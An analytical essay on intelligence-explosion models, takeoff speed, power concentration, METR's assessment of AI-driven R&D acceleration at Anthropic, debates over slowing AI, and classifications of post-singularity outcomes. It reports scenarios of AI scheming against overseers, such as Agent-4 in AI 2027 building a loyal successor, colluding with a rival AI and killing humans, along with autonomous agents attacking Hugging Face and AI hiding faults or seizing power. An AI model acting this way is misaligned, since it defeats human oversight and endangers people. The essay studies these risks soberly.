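Sandberg summarizes a 1985 model of the computer route by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Researchers make computing cheaper, and a fixed yearly budget buys artificial researchers, who help the humans make it cheaper still. The model starts when machines have roughly human ability and the price of computing is halving every four years. If the budget at first buys as many artificial researchers each year as there are human ones, the equation reaches infinity in four to five years. With a hundredth of that budget, it takes about 21 years, which is less than five times as long, because each improvement in computing lets the budget buy more researchers, who speed up further improvement. The result depends on the assumption that twice as many researchers always make computing improve twice as fast.

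In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the assumptions behind such arguments more carefully. His first premise is that there will be AI at least as intelligent as humans. The second is that if there is such AI, AI more intelligent than humans will follow, and the third is that this will lead to superintelligence. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also qualified every premise by allowing that something could prevent it, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

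Chalmers argues that AI could go beyond human intelligence because of how people would have built it. Parents create human-level minds without knowing how to create better ones, but engineers who reached human level by writing better programs, or by training them for longer, could probably take the same method further. This argument is weaker for a copy of a human brain, since someone could copy a brain accurately without understanding how to improve it.

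The final step assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine can design one that is 10% better than itself, the twenty-fifth redesign is more than ten times as good as the original. But if the first improvement is 10% and each later one is half as large as the last, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Good's argument doesn't rule out either case, and Chalmers's premise that superintelligence follows is more doubtful the more plausible the second case is.

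Chalmers also distinguished an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion, in which minds run faster without becoming cleverer. Suppose a team of researchers who run as software takes two years to design a computer twice as fast, then moves onto it. The next doubling takes the team one year, then six months, then three. These periods add up to four years, so in theory the team would be infinitely fast after four years. In practice, limits on hardware speed would stop the process, and so would any step that can't speed up with the researchers' thoughts, such as building a factory.

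Hanson's economy of copied minds, or brain emulations, could grow fast without either kind of explosion. In his model of machine intelligence, computers at first complement skilled workers and so raise the demand for them. As computers become cheaper, they begin to replace workers, and wages then fall with the price of a machine that can do the same job. The economy grows at least ten times as fast as today, partly because Hanson assumes that computer technology improves faster than other technology, and partly because factories can make machine workers to meet demand, while humans take years to grow up. If this faster growth also sped up research, which Hanson does not assume, the change would come sooner.

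Such rapid growth would not necessarily raise average incomes. Hanson expects the number of artificial workers to rise until their income is close to the cost of running them. Whether humans gained would depend on whether they kept their share of capital, such as stocks and land.

### Three feedback loops in AI

Companies improve AI in several ways that differ in speed, whereas Good wrote as if one machine designed the next. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops.

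In the software loop, AI systems improve the methods and data for training AI. The main delay is training a leading model, which takes roughly three months, although some improvements to a finished model take only days. In the chip technology loop, AI systems do the research of firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. Chipmakers need many months to put a new design into production and build up a stock. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the factories. A new chip factory takes years to build.

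Forethought expects software research to be automated first, because all the work is on computers and AI companies have data on how their own staff do it. Chip research would come next, because it relies more on physical experiments and on skills that experts pass on in person. Chip production would come last, because it needs advanced robots. Each loop would probably still be running when the next one started, so an explosion could be driven by software alone, by software and chip research, or by all three.

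| Explosion | What AI has to automate | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months | About 50% | About 10¹² times |
| AI-technology | AI and chip research | Many months | About 75% | About 10¹⁸ times |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus mining, building and manufacturing | Years | About 90% | About 10²³ times |

The last column refers to effective computing power, which counts better software as extra hardware. The full-stack figure uses only energy available on Earth. Forethought calls its numbers very rough, and the percentages leave out obstacles such as war and regulation.

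Automation alone would not guarantee an explosion. Progress speeds up when AI first takes over a loop, but it may slow again if further improvements are too hard to find. Forethought's condition for continued acceleration is that each doubling of research effort must more than double the output. For software, it cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of output for each doubling of cognitive work, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That range includes values below and above the threshold of 1, so the evidence allows either outcome.

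A simple calculation shows how much depends on this number, which I call r in the formula below because φ already has another meaning.

If the quality of software rises with total research effort to the power r, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to that quality, then Sandberg's equation applies with φ equal to 2 − 1/r. Growth is exponential when r is 1, and an r of 2 gives the bottom row of the first table. If the first doubling takes three months, the 40 doublings that Forethought leaves room for in software would take ten years when r is 1, a little over two years when r is 1.2, and more than 1,300 years when r is 0.8.

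The calculation is too simple to be a forecast. It holds r constant up to the limit, and the two-year figure requires the last doublings to take about a day, far less time than it takes to train a new model today. But it explains how small differences in well-informed people's estimates of the returns to research can lead to wide disagreement about an explosion.

Forethought considers several scenarios plausible. Software and chip research might be too weak to accelerate by themselves, so that progress stays near its 2020–2024 pace until robots build factories in large numbers. A software explosion might multiply effective computing power by about a thousand and then stall, with further growth coming more slowly from industrial expansion. Or it might multiply effective computing power by a million or more within months and produce technology that shortens the delays in making chips. At the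 theoretical maximum, effective computing power would double about once a day, a hundred times as fast as in recent years.

### Why a software explosion would concentrate power more

A company that already owned many chips and the best algorithms could start a software explosion without new supplies. The United States has most of the computing power for AI and most of the leading developers. If each improvement helped the company make the next one, a lead of a few months could become enormous before a rival could respond. Forethought concludes that power could end up with one country or even one company.

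A full-stack explosion would need the cooperation of far more people. The company would depend on chip factories in Taiwan, on Dutch machines to equip them, and on mines, power stations and builders in many countries. These suppliers could demand a share of the proceeds or refuse to sell. Factories take years to build, which would give other firms time to copy the company's methods and governments time to pass laws. Forethought thinks that China and the Gulf states would play a larger part, since they can expand industry quickly.

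A full-stack explosion might still be undemocratic, with power spread among several authoritarian governments and a few dozen large firms and little left for anyone else. A company that had already gained a huge lead from software could also use it to buy or outcompete the owners of mines and factories, in which case a broad industrial expansion would not undo the earlier concentration of power. Whether a small group could turn such a lead into permanent rule is a separate question about distribution.

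### The case from diminishing returns

The computer scientist Toby Walsh argued in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2017) that a machine might improve itself forever without passing a certain level, because each gain could be smaller than the last. When he wrote, AI systems did very little AI research, and the dispute was about a hypothetical machine.

The philosopher David Thorstad gave the argument more empirical support in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace eventually took about 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Researchers find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more effort. Thorstad adds that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that computers are subject to physical limits. He thinks people who predict an explosion need much better evidence than they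 have offered.

The history of chips is weaker evidence against an explosion than it looks. An 18-fold increase in research effort is a little over four doublings, and chip density doubled about twenty times over the same four decades, so each doubling of effort brought roughly five doublings of density. Forethought uses a similar figure as evidence that chip research could sustain an explosion. Each researcher achieved less over time, but the return on doubling the whole workforce stayed far above the level that acceleration requires. Chip companies could expand their workforce only slowly, by hiring and training engineers, whereas in a feedback loop better chips would provide the additional workers.

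A narrower form of Thorstad's worry still applies. The figure of five covers laboratories and equipment as well as thinking, and AI would at first multiply only the thinking. Returns may also fall as chips approach physical limits. For software, the central estimate is only 1.2, which leaves little margin for error.

Steps that AI can't speed up are a more serious obstacle. If AI instantly completed the steps that take up 80% of a research project's time, and the rest took as long as before, the project would go only five times as fast, however clever the AI became. In AI research, the slow step could be experiments, which need large amounts of computing power that intelligence alone can't supply. Aghion, Jones and Jones make the same point about whole economies, where growth can depend more on essential tasks that are hard to improve than on what people do best.

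Researchers might get round some of these obstacles by designing experiments that need less computing power or by learning more from each one, but nobody knows how much this would help. Physical limits seem to leave room for improvement, because humans learn with far less computation than AI needs. Forethought estimates that a human mind takes about 10²⁴ operations to train and that the first AI to match the best humans might take 10²⁹. If so, software could become 100,000 times more efficient before it exceeded the efficiency of human learning.

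### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The debate about software returns now has some evidence from inside Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR received free access to Anthropic's models but no payment.

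METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. The main measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

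This result depends on how analysts treat the data. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that hardly anything had changed, so the confidence interval alone makes the finding look more certain than it is.

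Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further doubts that METR raised about its own figure. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress on these may be faster than on other tasks. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. But the estimate may be too low for future progress if AI takes over more of the research.

METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. This matters because model size could have explained earlier signs of acceleration. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model might have jumped ahead because it was unusually large, in which case progress would soon slow again. The article also said Anthropic might have tuned its models to its own tests. Ramez Naam, a writer on technology,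 tried to address this by having Claude convert the score to the public scale, but Anthropic's own model is a poor check on Anthropic's results.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI's help. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers other explanations, such as a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. She says any of these could have started the speed-up, but they don't explain why it has lasted. METR itself thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

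Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence. Even if the answers were accurate, the company as a whole could be working only twice as fast, which would happen if a little over half of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest did not change. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

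METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. The finding counts somewhat against Thorstad, but it covers only twelve months of a process that might run for many years.

Outsiders can check very little of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. That may be true, but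 Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points, though METR did publish findings that were awkward for the company, which is a reason to give that judgement some weight.

The assessment supports one form of accelerating growth, a software loop in which AI helps human researchers improve AI. It provides no evidence of a chip production loop or of faster growth in the wider economy. It also does not show full recursive self-improvement, since METR's sources inside the company said that AI mainly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions.

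It also can't show whether φ is above 1. A single rise in speed could mean that AI tools have raised g, the general pace, once, and that progress will continue at twice the old rate. It could equally be the initial jump that Forethought expects when automation begins, before diminishing returns take effect. Evidence of an explosion would be a series of rises in speed, each following an improvement in the models and occurring without a matching increase in computing power. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, but that extrapolation assumes the later rises will come.

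Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress, and in August the company said it did not believe its models had reached that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. McCandlish promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks. On 10 November, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, the company revised a filing to the American securities regulator to say that people should treat the threshold as reached. The policy also counts acceleration that the company expects, so the filing does not prove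 that the pace had doubled.

In December, Michael Sellitto, who leads Anthropic's policy work in Asia and the Pacific, said that models might train their successors without human oversight as early as 2027 if nobody intervened. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that he called this "extremely dangerous" and proposed a mandatory pause between training a model and using it to train the next. Such a pause would lengthen the shortest delay in Forethought's three loops. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day pause, which would add about 15% to a three-month training cycle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed 60 to 90 days, which would add about 67–100%. Any fixed minimum would keep the time between generations from shrinking indefinitely, but a company could still make large gains during each pause if the rule did not cover improvements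 to models it had already trained.

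## Speed, spread and the number of powerful actors

Two paths can depend on the same feedback loops and still differ in how long the change takes, where it happens and how many powers remain at the end. These can vary separately, so an argument against sudden change may not be an argument against concentrated power. People often picture only two combinations. In one, a single laboratory makes a sudden breakthrough and ends up ruling the world. In the other, the whole economy gradually speeds up and many powers share the result.

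### How to measure speed

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the best-known scale of takeoff speed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. As AI Impacts summarizes it, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. A three-month takeoff is moderate on this scale, although many people would now call it fast.

In a conference talk, Vinge (2005) divided takeoffs into soft and hard. A soft takeoff takes years, and people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors.

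Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. World output currently grows by about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be faster than any growth the world economy has had.

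| | Slow or soft | Fast or hard | What the author measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Decades or centuries | Minutes to days | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence |
| Vinge | Years | Perhaps under 100 hours | Length of the whole transition |
| Christiano | Output doubles in four years before it doubles in one | Output doubles in one year first | World economic output |

Bostrom would call a two-year transition moderate, and Vinge would call it soft. Christiano could call it either slow or fast, depending on how much the economy had already gained from weaker AI.

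*A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace any worker and AI output triples every year. If human output grows by 3% a year and AI starts by producing a little over 1% as much as people do, total output grows by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 53% in the first four years, then doubles in the fifth. This takeoff counts as slow because output more than doubles over the four years before it first doubles in one. If AI output grew fivefold each year instead, total output would rise by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast.

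A smooth takeoff can also be very quick. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, expected a slow takeoff because it is easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would build a slightly worse AGI first, and it would already transform the economy. Critics point out that a nearly finished version can be almost useless. The first nuclear reactor was nearly able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did so, but it was still useless as a source of power. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no science. Christiano responds to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not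 selecting for scientific ability, whereas engineers try to make every version of their AI useful. Their efforts make useful intermediate systems likely, but don't guarantee that these systems will spread through the economy before their successors arrive.

The test can also miss a transfer of power that happens before output rises. An AI system that could break into military networks might seize control of a country while the world economy was still growing by 3%. By the time growth figures were unusual, it would be too late to do much about the takeover.

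In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano predicted much faster progress within a year or two as AI automates AI research. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano saw a reasonable chance that within a year companies would produce systems much better than humans at almost everything. If such systems soon doubled world output in a single year, his 2018 prediction that a four-year doubling would come first would be wrong, because there would have been no time for one.

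### Where the change happens and who holds power afterwards

Spread describes where the gains occur during a takeoff. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead while the rest of the world carries on much as before. In a global takeoff, many firms and countries improve together, partly by buying one another's products and copying one another's ideas. Christiano's 2018 essay treats speed and spread as a single question by contrasting a breakthrough within a small group with continuous acceleration across the economy.

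The number of powerful actors depends on who can make the final decisions. Bostrom uses the term "singleton" for a world with one decision-maker at the highest level. That decision-maker could be a dictator, an AI system or a democratic world government. A multipolar world has several rival powers, none of which can overrule the rest.

A slow, global change can end in a singleton. For example, two blocs might start with equally large economies, and AI might then raise growth to 10% a year in one and 5% in the other. People in both blocs get richer every year, but after fifty years the first economy is about ten times the size of the second. The first bloc can then afford armed forces and AI systems that the second cannot resist, and it takes over.

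A fast change can also leave several powerful actors. Three companies in different countries might all be one step short of superintelligence. If one finds the missing step on a Monday and spies pass it to the others by Wednesday, all three could have succeeded a week later. Each could then destroy the others' data centres but could not prevent retaliation, so none could give orders to the rest.

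These examples show that the features are independent in principle, but speed makes some outcomes more likely. If the leading project is six months ahead and takeoff lasts three months, that project finishes before its closest rival begins. If takeoff lasts twenty years, a six-month lead matters much less. A fast takeoff therefore makes a singleton more likely, unless rivals start almost level or can steal what the leader knows.

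Some people want to choose a combination deliberately. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a plan for a verified slowdown agreed between the United States and China, in which several companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. The plan is also meant to prevent one company or country from gaining all the power.

The economy could change faster than it ever has even if a deal postponed superintelligence for years. *AI 2040*, a scenario discussed in Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41*, illustrates this possibility, though the reviewer finds its economics absurd. In the scenario, a US-China deal delays superintelligence until 2040, but world output still grows by 50% in 2032 and by an average of 100% a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12%. Five years of growth at 100% would multiply output by 32 and would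 certainly require factories and power stations to expand at an unprecedented pace.

### How much people still do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) instead describes three futures that differ mainly in how much of AI development people still do.

In the first scenario, the trend stalls and companies spread today's AI through the economy. This might happen because more computing power and data don't produce good research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. Anthropic expects major changes even then. It reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities within weeks, and that fixing them became harder than finding them. A company of 100 people could increasingly do the work of 1,000. Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the capabilities it measures has yet stopped following the trend.

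In the second future, AI does most of the research work, but people choose the directions and judge the results. A company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks the evidence points this way. But the people who remain would limit the pace, and human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

In the third, AI systems design and build their own successors. The pace then depends on computing power and how efficiently the systems use it, while people mostly oversee the work and check the results. Aligned systems might solve problems that human researchers could not, or stop development if they saw it was unsafe. Or small faults in today's models might grow with each generation until people lost control. Anthropic admits people might be unable to tell which of these was happening.

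That admission matters because "oversight" can mean very different things. Supervisors have real power if they understand a new model and can reject it, but not if they are approving thousands of pages of work that nobody can follow. A company could therefore move from the second future to the third without changing anyone's job title.

The classification does not determine how fast change happens, how widely it spreads or how many powerful actors there are. In the second future, one company or twenty could have the enormous productivity gains. In the third, a shortage of computing power could still make progress slow. Anthropic also expects most people to notice the third future only as fast as hospitals, courts and other institutions can change. Greater intelligence does not remove the need to wait decades to learn what a drug does after decades of use, or to wait for an election whose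 date is fixed by a constitution.

### A shared path that divides

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario with one beginning and two endings. By the middle of 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has automated most of its research and progresses ten times as fast as it would without AI. It then builds Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

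In one ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, and this system eventually makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart. The two countries' AI systems merge their aims, gain control of the economy and kill nearly all humans. In the slowdown ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and returns to an older system whose reasoning people can read. From there, OpenBrain develops a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Most people live well, but a handful of them control the most powerful technology in the world.

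Both endings reach superintelligence within months of the decision, and neither leaves a balance of independent powers. They differ because in one, people used a short delay to replace a system they couldn't trust. Speed, spread and the number of actors are therefore not enough to predict which ending would follow.

The story is not evidence that such a delay would work, since its authors decided what would happen. Eli Lifland, one of them, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted it to be as plausible as such a detailed account could be. He says working through specific events is useful even when a particular one is unlikely. But each added detail is also one more thing that could turn out to be wrong.

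Its dates are also easy to misread. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that the story is close to their mode, the single most likely date, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Someone could give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still expect AGI to arrive after 2030. According to Mowshowitz in *AI #194*, Kokotajlo's baseline by November 2026 was an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz took that possibility seriously but thought many forecasters had overreacted to METR's report on Anthropic.

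### Whether abruptness is bad in itself

Sudden change is bad when people need time to adapt or to prevent a mistake that they couldn't undo. If AI takes over a profession in forty years, most of its members can work until they retire, but if it does so in two, employers will dismiss most of them. In other cases, sudden change is better than gradual change. If a fatal disease disappears overnight instead of over ten years, fewer people die.

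In his 2005 talk, Vinge saw many reasons for hope about a soft takeoff but found it very hard to be optimistic about a hard one. In his view, a hard takeoff would be more like a natural disaster than a social change, and rational planning for it might be impossible. It could start as a side effect of an innocent experiment or at the height of an arms race. If the entire change took four days, people would have no chance to learn from early mistakes.

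Vinge thought bans on research would be futile, so he hoped people would strengthen their own minds with computers. Researchers might then keep up with events even if the transition was no slower. His friend Mike Gannis objected that humans carry millions of years of violent evolution in their brains, while designed machines might be less destructive. Vinge accepted that the danger was real and proposed that research on human enhancement should be public and benefit as many people as possible. That might stop one group from keeping the technology to itself, but it wouldn't make the enhanced people less violent.

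A soft takeoff is safer only if problems show up early and people respond to them. *Redefining Fast Takeoff* reports Bostrom's argument that a slow takeoff should give humanity time to coordinate and solve alignment. But an AI system might hide its faults until it was powerful, in which case a longer takeoff would give people little warning. Governments might also see the warnings and ignore them.

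Altman (2025), in *The Gentle Singularity*, was much more relaxed about speed. He wrote that takeoff had started and would probably feel "impressive but manageable" to live through. He argued that exponential progress looks vertical looking ahead and flat looking back, but is one smooth curve. He expected whole classes of jobs to disappear and the world to become rich enough to try policies it could not afford before. He thought companies should first solve alignment, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country own too much of it.

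Altman is right that people quickly get used to new technology. But a smooth curve of progress can still be steep, and he himself suggests that researchers might one day do a decade's work in a month. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution is weak because workers and governments had generations to adjust to it. His plan also depends on people solving alignment before superintelligence arrives, and faster progress leaves less time for that.

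By September 2026 Altman was more worried about pace, and he agreed when Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued a goal nobody gave them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

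Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek wider agreement, including with authoritarian states. Training and research would continue. He thought even one or two extra years, if researchers used them well, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the uses he had in mind for that time, such as more testing and research into what happens inside AI models.

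He also explained that he had not wanted a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to show the faults that worry him now, and studying those models would have been like studying human psychology through bacteria. If he is right, an extra year is more useful once dangerous behaviour has appeared in systems that people can still control. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the related argument that it can make sense to give up time before takeoff to gain time during it. This is risky because starting sooner certainly shortens the time before takeoff but may not make the takeoff slower.

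### Smith's objections to slowing down

In November 2026, the American economist Noah Smith questioned the whole debate in his newsletter Noahpinion. He argued that if an intelligence explosion starts once AI reaches a certain level, slower progress only postpones it. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. He thought only a complete halt would prevent it, and agreed with Vinge that competition makes a halt impossible.

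Smith's arithmetic is reasonable, and he may be right that a permanent halt is impossible, but a delay can still change the outcome. A town that learns a flood will come two years later than expected can build a wall. Whether delay helps with AI depends on what people can achieve in the extra time. On that question, Smith argues that once an explosion begins, human alignment research will immediately fall behind and the superintelligence will decide on its own alignment.

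This argument doesn't account for the importance of the system that starts the explosion. If AI systems will do the later alignment work, the aims of the first ones matter greatly, and people train those first systems before the explosion begins. Extra time at that stage could be especially valuable. Smith's pessimism would be justified if good aims always broke down over many generations of redesign, but he doesn't show that they do, and Anthropic treats this as an open question.

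An intelligence explosion may also not happen. Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, a guest essay for Smith's newsletter, that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Smith concedes that slowing down might help alignment research catch up if progress is steady, so the case for delay is stronger if Naam is right.

Smith's other main argument is that an explosion might be hard to distinguish from current progress. In three years, AI went from being unable to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, and nobody counted that as an explosion. He expects that at the present rate AI will seem godlike within our lifetimes even without one. In an earlier Noahpinion post, *What will more intelligence actually do for us?*, he observed that superhuman AI had arrived in many fields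 while most people still commuted, worked and collected their pay as before.

This is a good reason not to expect an explosion in AI research to transform daily life at once. Smith notes that technologies such as electric power brought rapid local gains only once they were worth adopting. But people in the laboratories could still notice the faster pace of research. METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. If each new generation of models took a year, developers could use the findings before building the next one, but if each took three days, the findings would arrive about fourteen generations late.

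His two arguments also conflict. If alignment research can keep up with steady progress but not with an explosion, these two scenarios differ in the way that matters most for safety, even if they look the same to a commuter.

### What a slow path buys and what it costs

A slow path gives researchers time to study each system before they build a stronger one, and lets more people take part in decisions. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a rapid change would force societies to settle questions such as what rights digital minds have and who owns resources in space without long debate or trial and error. Some of those decisions might be very hard to reverse.

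The most direct harm from a delay is that benefits arrive later. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years afterwards. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of these deaths, a two-year delay would mean 12 million more deaths. Since just over eight billion people are alive, the same delay would save more lives than that, on average, if it reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by more than about 0.15 percentage points. The calculation leaves out future generations and assumes that the cures would arrive at once, but it shows that a delay can be justified even if it postpones large medical benefits, provided it makes catastrophe less likely.

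A delay might also make catastrophe more likely. Anthropic warns that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up. Christiano, who wants to slow down, worries that security at the leading companies is too weak. If they built a very powerful system and held it back for safety reasons, someone might steal it, or the methods for building it might leak. A longer takeoff also gives thieves more time, so any slowdown has to include better security.

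Political agreement would be difficult. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times attacked it as an attempt to hold China back. Anthropic says training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and anyone who secretly continued could take the lead. One company could stop immediately on its own, but this would mainly change which company was in front.

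In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this seems to assume that only American companies would pause, and asked whether Amodei would support a pause that included every relevant country. If Amodei's objection is that other countries would not stop, the answer is better verification and a treaty. If he would oppose a pause even if everyone joined it, he has to argue that developers can make AI safe while they continue to build it.

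The form of a slowdown also affects who holds power. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Elon Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from some misuse, but it would also let a few companies keep improving systems that nobody else had. Their lead would grow while the change looked slow from outside.

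## How the outcomes are classified, from best to worst

*AI 2027* has two endings, but philosophers, scientists and bloggers have drawn up much longer lists of the worlds that could follow a singularity, and some have ranked them. How an author classifies these worlds depends heavily on the criterion used. A thriving democracy and a comfortable human zoo belong in the same class if the only criterion is whether humans survive, but they are far apart if the criterion is who is in charge.

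### What becomes of humans

Chalmers's 2010 paper lists four options for people in a world with minds greater than theirs: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. In isolation, humans survive but have little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side keeps to a virtual world. In inferiority, both share a world and humans are the lesser party. In integration, people become superintelligent by enhancing their brains or by uploading, which means copying the contents of a brain onto a computer.

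From the standpoint of human self-interest, Chalmers preferred integration. Isolation seemed to him like a culture shutting itself off from progress elsewhere. Inferiority might not work at all, because artificial minds would run enormously faster than human ones, and it could make human lives much less significant. He thought inferiority might be more attractive if the AI systems cared above all about human happiness, but he would still rather be their peer. He was less sure which choice would be morally better if people could either enhance themselves or create an objectively better species.

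The four options apply only once AI has passed human intelligence, so they leave out a future in which nobody builds such AI. They also don't specify who is in charge. A superintelligence that obeys an elected parliament and one that rules everybody would both leave humans inferior in ability, but most people would care a great deal about the difference.

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark first asks readers whether they want superintelligence at all, whether humans should continue, merge with machines or give way to them, and who should be in control. He also asks whether AI should be conscious, whether the aim should be more happiness or less suffering, whether life should spread into space, and whether a civilization needs a purpose that readers can sympathize with. He then describes twelve scenarios and tabulates their features. The table below gives three basic features,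 with answers inferred from his descriptions.

| Scenario | What happens | Superintelligence? | Humans? | Humans in control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian utopia | Humans and uploads abolish property and guarantee everyone an income | No | Yes | Yes |
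| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes little | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happy and lets them feel in control | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine an AI and use it for good or ill | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humans | Yes | No | – |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Yes | No | – |
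| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who lament their fate | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | No | Yes | Yes, a few |
| Reversion | People return to a pre-technological society | No | Yes | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out by other means | No | No | – |

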